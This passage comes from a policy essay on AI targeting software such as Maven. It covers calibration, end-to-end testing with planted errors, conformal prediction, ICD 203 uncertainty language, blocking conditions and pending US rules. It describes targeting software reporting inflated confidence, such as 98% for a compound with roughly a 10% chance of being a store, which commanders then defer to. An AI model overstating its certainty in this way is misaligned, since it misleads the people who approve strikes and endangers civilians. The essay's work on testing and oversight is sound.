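By 2026, the 60% figure had been applied to a different war. Developments Today states that Maven's "overall targeting accuracy in the Iran campaign" was about 60%, and that roughly two in five of its targets contained errors serious enough to affect the strike. That would be about 5,200 of the 13,000 targets that US forces reportedly struck in Iran. The article cites Defense News, but its original source is probably *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone,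 2026), which Military Times published and circulated to Defense News. Livingstone's article gives the same 60%, 84% and 30% figures, but credits them to Pentagon data in the 2024 Bloomberg report and doesn't apply them to the Iran campaign.

Even in its original setting, the 60% is little help in estimating false identifications. Suppose 100 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks and Maven finds 60 of them. If it also mislabels 1% of the other vehicles as tanks, 87% of the vehicles it labels as tanks will be tanks. If it mislabels 10% of them, only 40% will be. The public accounts don't give this mislabeling rate. The 60% also measures only the models that label images, which CSIS distinguishes from the Maven Smart System that displays their output. It doesn't apply to a school whose military label came from an old database.

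### Tests of the whole chain

Testers can learn a lot without knowing what a compound really is, as long as they know what they changed in its file. They can add copies, swap identities or make records older, and check whether the stated probability moves as it should. With the same assumptions as in the earlier examples, the correct responses are:

| Change to the file | Correct probability before | Correct probability after |
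|---|---|---|
| Add four copies of the only post | 17% | 17% |
| Replace the only post with one about an unrelated building | 17% | 4.8% |
| Make four independent posts ten years older | 93% | 69% |
| Add a post by a separate witness | 17% | 44% |

A system whose confidence jumps to 98% after the copies arrive is treating each copy as independent evidence. The separate witness is a control, because a system that could only lower its estimates would pass the other tests.

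The altered files should go through every step, from matching to the commander's approval, because the chain can fail even when each stage passes its own test, for instance if the fusion program treats an 80% match as certain. The most important result is the share of planted errors still present in approved files. Reviewers shouldn't know which files are tests, and testers should work in a separate copy of the database so that a planted record can't end up on a real target list. Afterwards, someone who wasn't involved should try to work out from the file what each piece of software contributed. CENTCOM could not do this for al-Rawi.

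Sample size limits these tests too. If the chain catches all 300 planted swaps, it probably misses fewer than 1% of swaps like those, but it might still miss swaps that occur naturally. The difference can be large, as in the copying experiments, where software that caught most edited articles caught none of the full rewrites.

It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon tests Maven this way. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of the testing of autonomous and AI-enabled weapons.

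### Abstention and conformal prediction

A program can abstain, or decline to answer, when it is unsure. A confidence threshold alone doesn't make the remaining answers reliable. In the table of 1,000 compounds, a program that abstained below 95% confidence would answer for 50 and be wrong about ten of those.

A guarantee about the program's error rate has to come from test results. If developers fix the threshold first, and the program then makes no errors in 300 new cases that it answers, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of its answers are wrong on cases of the same kind. If they instead try 20 thresholds on the same 300 cases and keep the one that looks best, the guarantee no longer holds, because that threshold may have done well by chance.

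Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and other researchers have developed since the 1990s, turns a program's scores into a set of possible answers. The set contains the true answer with at least a chosen probability, even if the program is badly overconfident. Suppose the target is 95% and developers have 99 compounds whose true use they know:

1. For each compound, they subtract the probability that the program gave to the true answer from 1. A high score means the program was badly wrong.
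2. They sort the scores and take the 95th lowest as the cutoff. Say it is 0.985.
3. For a new compound, they keep every answer whose score would be no higher than the cutoff. Here that means every answer to which the program gives at least 1.5%.

Suppose the program gives the walled compound a 98% probability of being a weapons store and a 2% probability of being harmless. Its past mistakes show that 2% is too high to rule out, so both answers stay in the set and the program has in effect abstained.

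The guarantee holds because the new compound's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, provided the compound comes from the same source as the other 99. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set includes the true answer.

The guarantee is an average over all compounds, so it can hide the same failure as an average calibration error. Among 2,100 compounds, a 95% guarantee permits 105 misses. A program could give "weapons store" as its only answer 100 times, each time for a harmless compound, and still meet the guarantee. Developers can calibrate on harmless compounds separately, which limits the share for which the program leaves out the answer "harmless". With 2,000 harmless compounds, a limit of 5% allows 100 such errors on average, and a limit of 0.1% allows two. But the stricter limit requires at least 999 harmless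 compounds whose use the developers have confirmed.

Both guarantees fail when conditions change and new cases no longer resemble those used for calibration. In the Air Force's test of a target-recognition program, if the program had been calibrated on images from the first sensor, neither guarantee would have applied to images from the second. An armed group that learns what the software looks for can cause the same problem by changing its behaviour.

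Statisticians can sometimes correct for a change if they know exactly what it was, such as a higher proportion of old images. Other versions of conformal prediction widen the sets after each mistake, but they need someone to report the mistakes. After Minab, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, CNN's sources said, while its commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

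## What the decision-maker should be told about uncertainty

Even well-tested software can mislead a commander by the way it presents a result. If a display shows only "98%", the commander can't tell that the figure comes from five copies of one old post, or that the post may be about another building. US intelligence agencies have had rules for expressing uncertainty since 2007, and those rules are a reasonable starting point for a target file.

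### The intelligence agencies' standard

The current rules, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), are better known as ICD 203. They come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. An analyst who puts a probability into words must use one of seven terms or its listed synonym. The last column shows what each term would mean for a list of 1,000 targets:

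| Term | Probability | False identifications in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 950–990 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 800–950 |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 550–800 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 450–550 |
| Likely | 55–80% | 200–450 |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 50–200 |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 10–50 |

On this scale, the software rated the walled compound "almost certain" to be a weapons store, while the corrected estimate of 10% is "very unlikely". But the terms are too coarse for approving an attack. "Very likely" could describe the identifications on a target list with 50 false ones or on a list with 200. The scale also stops at 99%, but a commander who considers a wrongful strike 200 times worse than a missed target would need a probability of 99.5%.

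ICD 203 separates the likelihood of a claim from the analyst's confidence in the evidence, and bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Suppose two compounds each have a 10% probability of being a weapons store. The first estimate comes from inspections of hundreds of similar compounds, while the second comes from guesses, and changing one of those guesses could move it anywhere from 0.2% to 56%. A further check is therefore much more likely to change the commander's mind about the second compound.

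The directive never defines high, moderate or low confidence. A critique by the National Intelligence University (2024), the agencies' own college, found that agencies used different criteria, that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and that senior readers were confused. Its research ended in April 2019, so practice may have improved. The critique also gives an example of a pairing that makes no sense, in which an analyst judges an invasion almost certain but has low confidence in that judgement. Weak evidence should not have moved the probability so far from the base rate. The software's 98% for the compound is the same mistake, but it is harder to notice because no statement of low confidence accompanies the number.

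ICD 203 also requires analysts to describe the age of their information, gaps in it, significant contrary evidence, and what would change their judgement. The directive applies to "analytic products" and does not mention targeting, so it is unclear whether a target file has to meet these requirements.

### How people read "likely"

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that wrote it, had meant a probability of about 65%. He asked colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

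Fixed definitions of probability terms don't prevent misunderstanding if readers never look them up. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people in an online experiment published in 2019. Without the definitions, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. When the range appeared in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the figure rose to 66%. Putting the ranges in a table that readers could open with a click, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made no substantial difference. The participants were not military officers, but the result is a good reason to print the range beside the term every time.

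Precise probabilities also contain useful information that is lost in rounding. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into broad bands like those in ICD 203, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Targeting staff may not estimate probabilities as well as these forecasters, who got regular feedback, because targeting staff often never learn whether they were right.

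In survey experiments with national security professionals, published in 2017, Friedman and other colleagues found that people who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. A commander should therefore get a number, preferably from a tested method.

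In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the sources. According to the National Intelligence University, the agency ended the trial, though some later reports still gave numerical odds.

### The information that would expose each error

A better-calibrated total would help the commander, but it wouldn't show reviewers what to check. For that they need the information behind the total.

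The most useful item for catching misassociation is the probability that the evidence concerns this object, because it limits how far the evidence can raise the final probability. With the earlier 80% chance that the posts concern the compound, even unlimited posts could not raise the probability above 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 4.8%, or 81%. The 30% chance that a store has since changed use lowers that maximum to 57%. A reviewer who saw the 80% and 30% figures beside "98%" would know that the software had ignored at least one of them.

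For copied reports, the file should state how many reports there are, how many known origins they have, and how many nobody has traced. Reviewers need to follow up differently on "five reports, one origin" than on "five reports, origins unknown". The software should apply the same rule to reports that a building is civilian, but show reviewers the result both with and without the untraced reports, because ignoring real witnesses who say a building is a family home could be fatal.

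To expose a stale record, the file should show when someone last observed the site, not only when someone last reviewed the file.

Contrary evidence needs its own entry because a single probability hides it. Unlike Kahn and colleagues, Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the *Vincennes*'s combat system labelled the Iranian airliner a fighter jet and that the crew deferred to the system. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's equipment had recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. On either account, the ship had evidence against an attack, but that evidence did not change the captain's decision.

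Reviewers also need to know whether the software's developers tested it in conditions similar to the current ones. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes that a regional commander certify, before using a targeting system, that testers have validated it for local civilian conditions and aid groups. This would catch a system trained in one war and used in another, but not a change within the region, such as the switch to a different sensor in the Air Force test. The software should therefore compare current conditions with the test conditions again for each target.

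Finally, the file should give past calibration at the stated confidence level, because an average over all levels can hide overconfidence at the top.

### How "98%" should have appeared

With invented details added to the earlier example, a report on the compound could fit on one screen:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judgement | Very unlikely (about 10%) to be a weapons store today |
| Range | 0.2% to 56% if one assumption changes |
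| Confidence in the evidence | Low |
| Right building? | 80% likely; a similar compound is two streets away |
| Independent origins | One; the other four posts are copies |
| Newest observation | 12 years old; a file review three weeks ago added no images |
| Contrary evidence | A business directory lists a bakery here; unchecked and not included in the 10% |
| Conditions tested? | No; developers tested the software on posts from other cities |
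| Past results at 98% | 40 of 50 compounds were stores |
| What would change the judgement | A new, independent sighting of weapons: up to 31%. A genuine bakery listing: down to 3% |

The last row assumes that the new sighting has a likelihood ratio of 4 and that the listing is four times as likely for a harmless compound as for a store.

Of 50 past compounds the software rated 98%, only 40 (80%) were stores. Reducing the 10% further for this reason would probably correct for the same errors twice, since copied posts and old records may be why the software was wrong about the other ten. The 80% is a reason to doubt the software's original figure, and with only 50 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

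The original 98% should stay in the file for investigators, but it should not appear at the top of the screen. People tend to shift their own confidence towards the confidence a machine reports, and a commander who reads "98%" first may treat everything below it as minor.

### Dismissible warnings and blocking conditions

A reviewer can close a warning and continue, as officials reportedly did with the alerts before Minab. A blocking condition prevents approval until someone supplies the missing information, such as a recent image of the site.

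Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when warnings are easy to dismiss. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of those decisions were correct, because the alerts were often irrelevant to the patient. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. If that pattern continued, a reminder that arrived with five others would be 17% as likely to be accepted as one that arrived alone.

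Blocking can work much better, but it can also harm patients. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an almost unavoidable block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians changed course after 57% of the blocking alerts, compared with 14% under the usual procedure. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

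False alarms can also lead people to turn off a warning. In Guam, US aviation authorities had disabled most of a system that alerted air traffic controllers when an aircraft flew too low, because it produced so many nuisance alerts. In 1997 a Korean Air jet hit a hill there, killing more than 220 people. US investigators listed the disabled system among the contributing factors.

For targeting, this evidence supports using a few blocking conditions rather than a long list of warnings. The earlier check of 1,000 targets flagged nine of the ten civilian sites and about 50 military ones. If reviewers dismissed 90% of these warnings without looking, they would probably examine only one of the nine civilian sites. If each flag instead blocked approval until someone had spent ten minutes checking it, the checks would take about ten hours in total.

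Conditions should be ones that someone can clear with evidence, such as no recent observation of a fixed site, no traced origin, an unchecked sign of civilian use, or software working outside its tested conditions. "Probability below 95%" is a poor condition on its own, because the compound passed that test at 98%. Clearing a condition should require the evidence itself. Otherwise a rushed analyst can just tick a box marked "imagery checked", and the block becomes another warning that is easy to dismiss.

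A commander facing a rocket launcher that is about to fire needs a way to override the system's block. The system could let a named senior officer do this if the officer records a reason. Testers could then count the overrides and check how often the targets were real. If officers override nine blocks in ten, either the condition for blocking is badly chosen or the staff have stopped taking it seriously.

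### What official rules and proposals require

The main US policy on AI in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. All of these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive largely doesn't cover software that only recommends a target to a person.

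On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI for national security to be reliable and robust, and defines robustness to include performance outside intended operating conditions. It sets no requirements for calibration or for how a system should report doubt, but the standard testing methods that officials must submit within 120 days could cover both. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from systems that recommend targets.

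Congress may widen the directive's scope. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force, including target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". The Senate version would also cover AI used in targeting, and would require realistic testing, a repository of failures, and training in how to question or override the software. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions by mid-October. The two chambers still had to agree on one text.

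Two of the separate Senate bills come closer to the problem. Senator Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to people for extra review. That could help when software reports low confidence in its uncertain outputs, but a confident error like the compound's 98% might never trigger a review. Senator Slotkin's would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained people. A badly overconfident system could still meet that standard. If people and software are both right 84% of the time, the software passes even if it reports 98% confidence every time. The Senate defence bill adopted the ban without the waiver, and so apparently without the error-rate test.

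Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares these proposals and finds that they give little guidance on what successful testing should demonstrate. None of the provisions it describes would make the Pentagon check whether targets rated 95% are real 95% of the time. The 2026 defence act may offer a quicker route. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain that it already requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, and the Pentagon could add a calibration check to that framework without waiting for Congress.

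International texts are more general. In recommendations to the UN Secretary-General in 2025, the ICRC urged states to ensure that decision-support systems assist human judgement rather than replace it. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in Spain, endorsed commitments on human responsibility, testing and training, but the United States and China did not. UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI mainly call for further discussion. None of these texts limits how far a system's stated confidence may exceed its accuracy.

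ICD 203 comes closest, because it requires analysts to state their doubts clearly enough for someone to check the judgement later. But it doesn't require agencies to record how often those judgements turn out to be right.

### Overload, delay and false precision

A commander who approves hundreds of targets a day can't study ten entries for each. The reviewer needs most of the entries to find the error. The commander needs the judgement, its range and any unmet condition, and these should be visible without a click, because a linked table did little to help readers in Wintle's experiment. The extra paperwork is also small by military standards. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page instruction on developing targets.

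Delay is a more serious objection for moving targets. Staff with minutes to decide could enter "not checked", which takes seconds and is much more informative than a blank. For fixed sites, staff can do most of the work before a war. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight of AI planning tools but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the tools improve. Tying conditions to test results would partly solve this, since better software would trigger fewer of them.

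Taking care to avoid harming civilians may reduce military effectiveness less than commanders fear. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan that attributed half of all civilian-harm incidents to misidentification. Among special operations missions, success rates rose as rates of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence or easier missions could explain both trends, so this doesn't prove that caution caused the successes. But it is evidence that protecting civilians doesn't always conflict with mission success.

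A number such as 10% looks more exact than the guesses behind it. Giving a range beside it helps, and so does rounding, because the guesses in the example are too rough to distinguish 10% from 12%. Replacing the number with "very unlikely" would hide the guesses, and readers would supply their own numbers. The greater danger is that an officer with no data will invent "95%" because the form requires a figure. The form should allow the answer "no basis for an estimate", and that answer should block approval.
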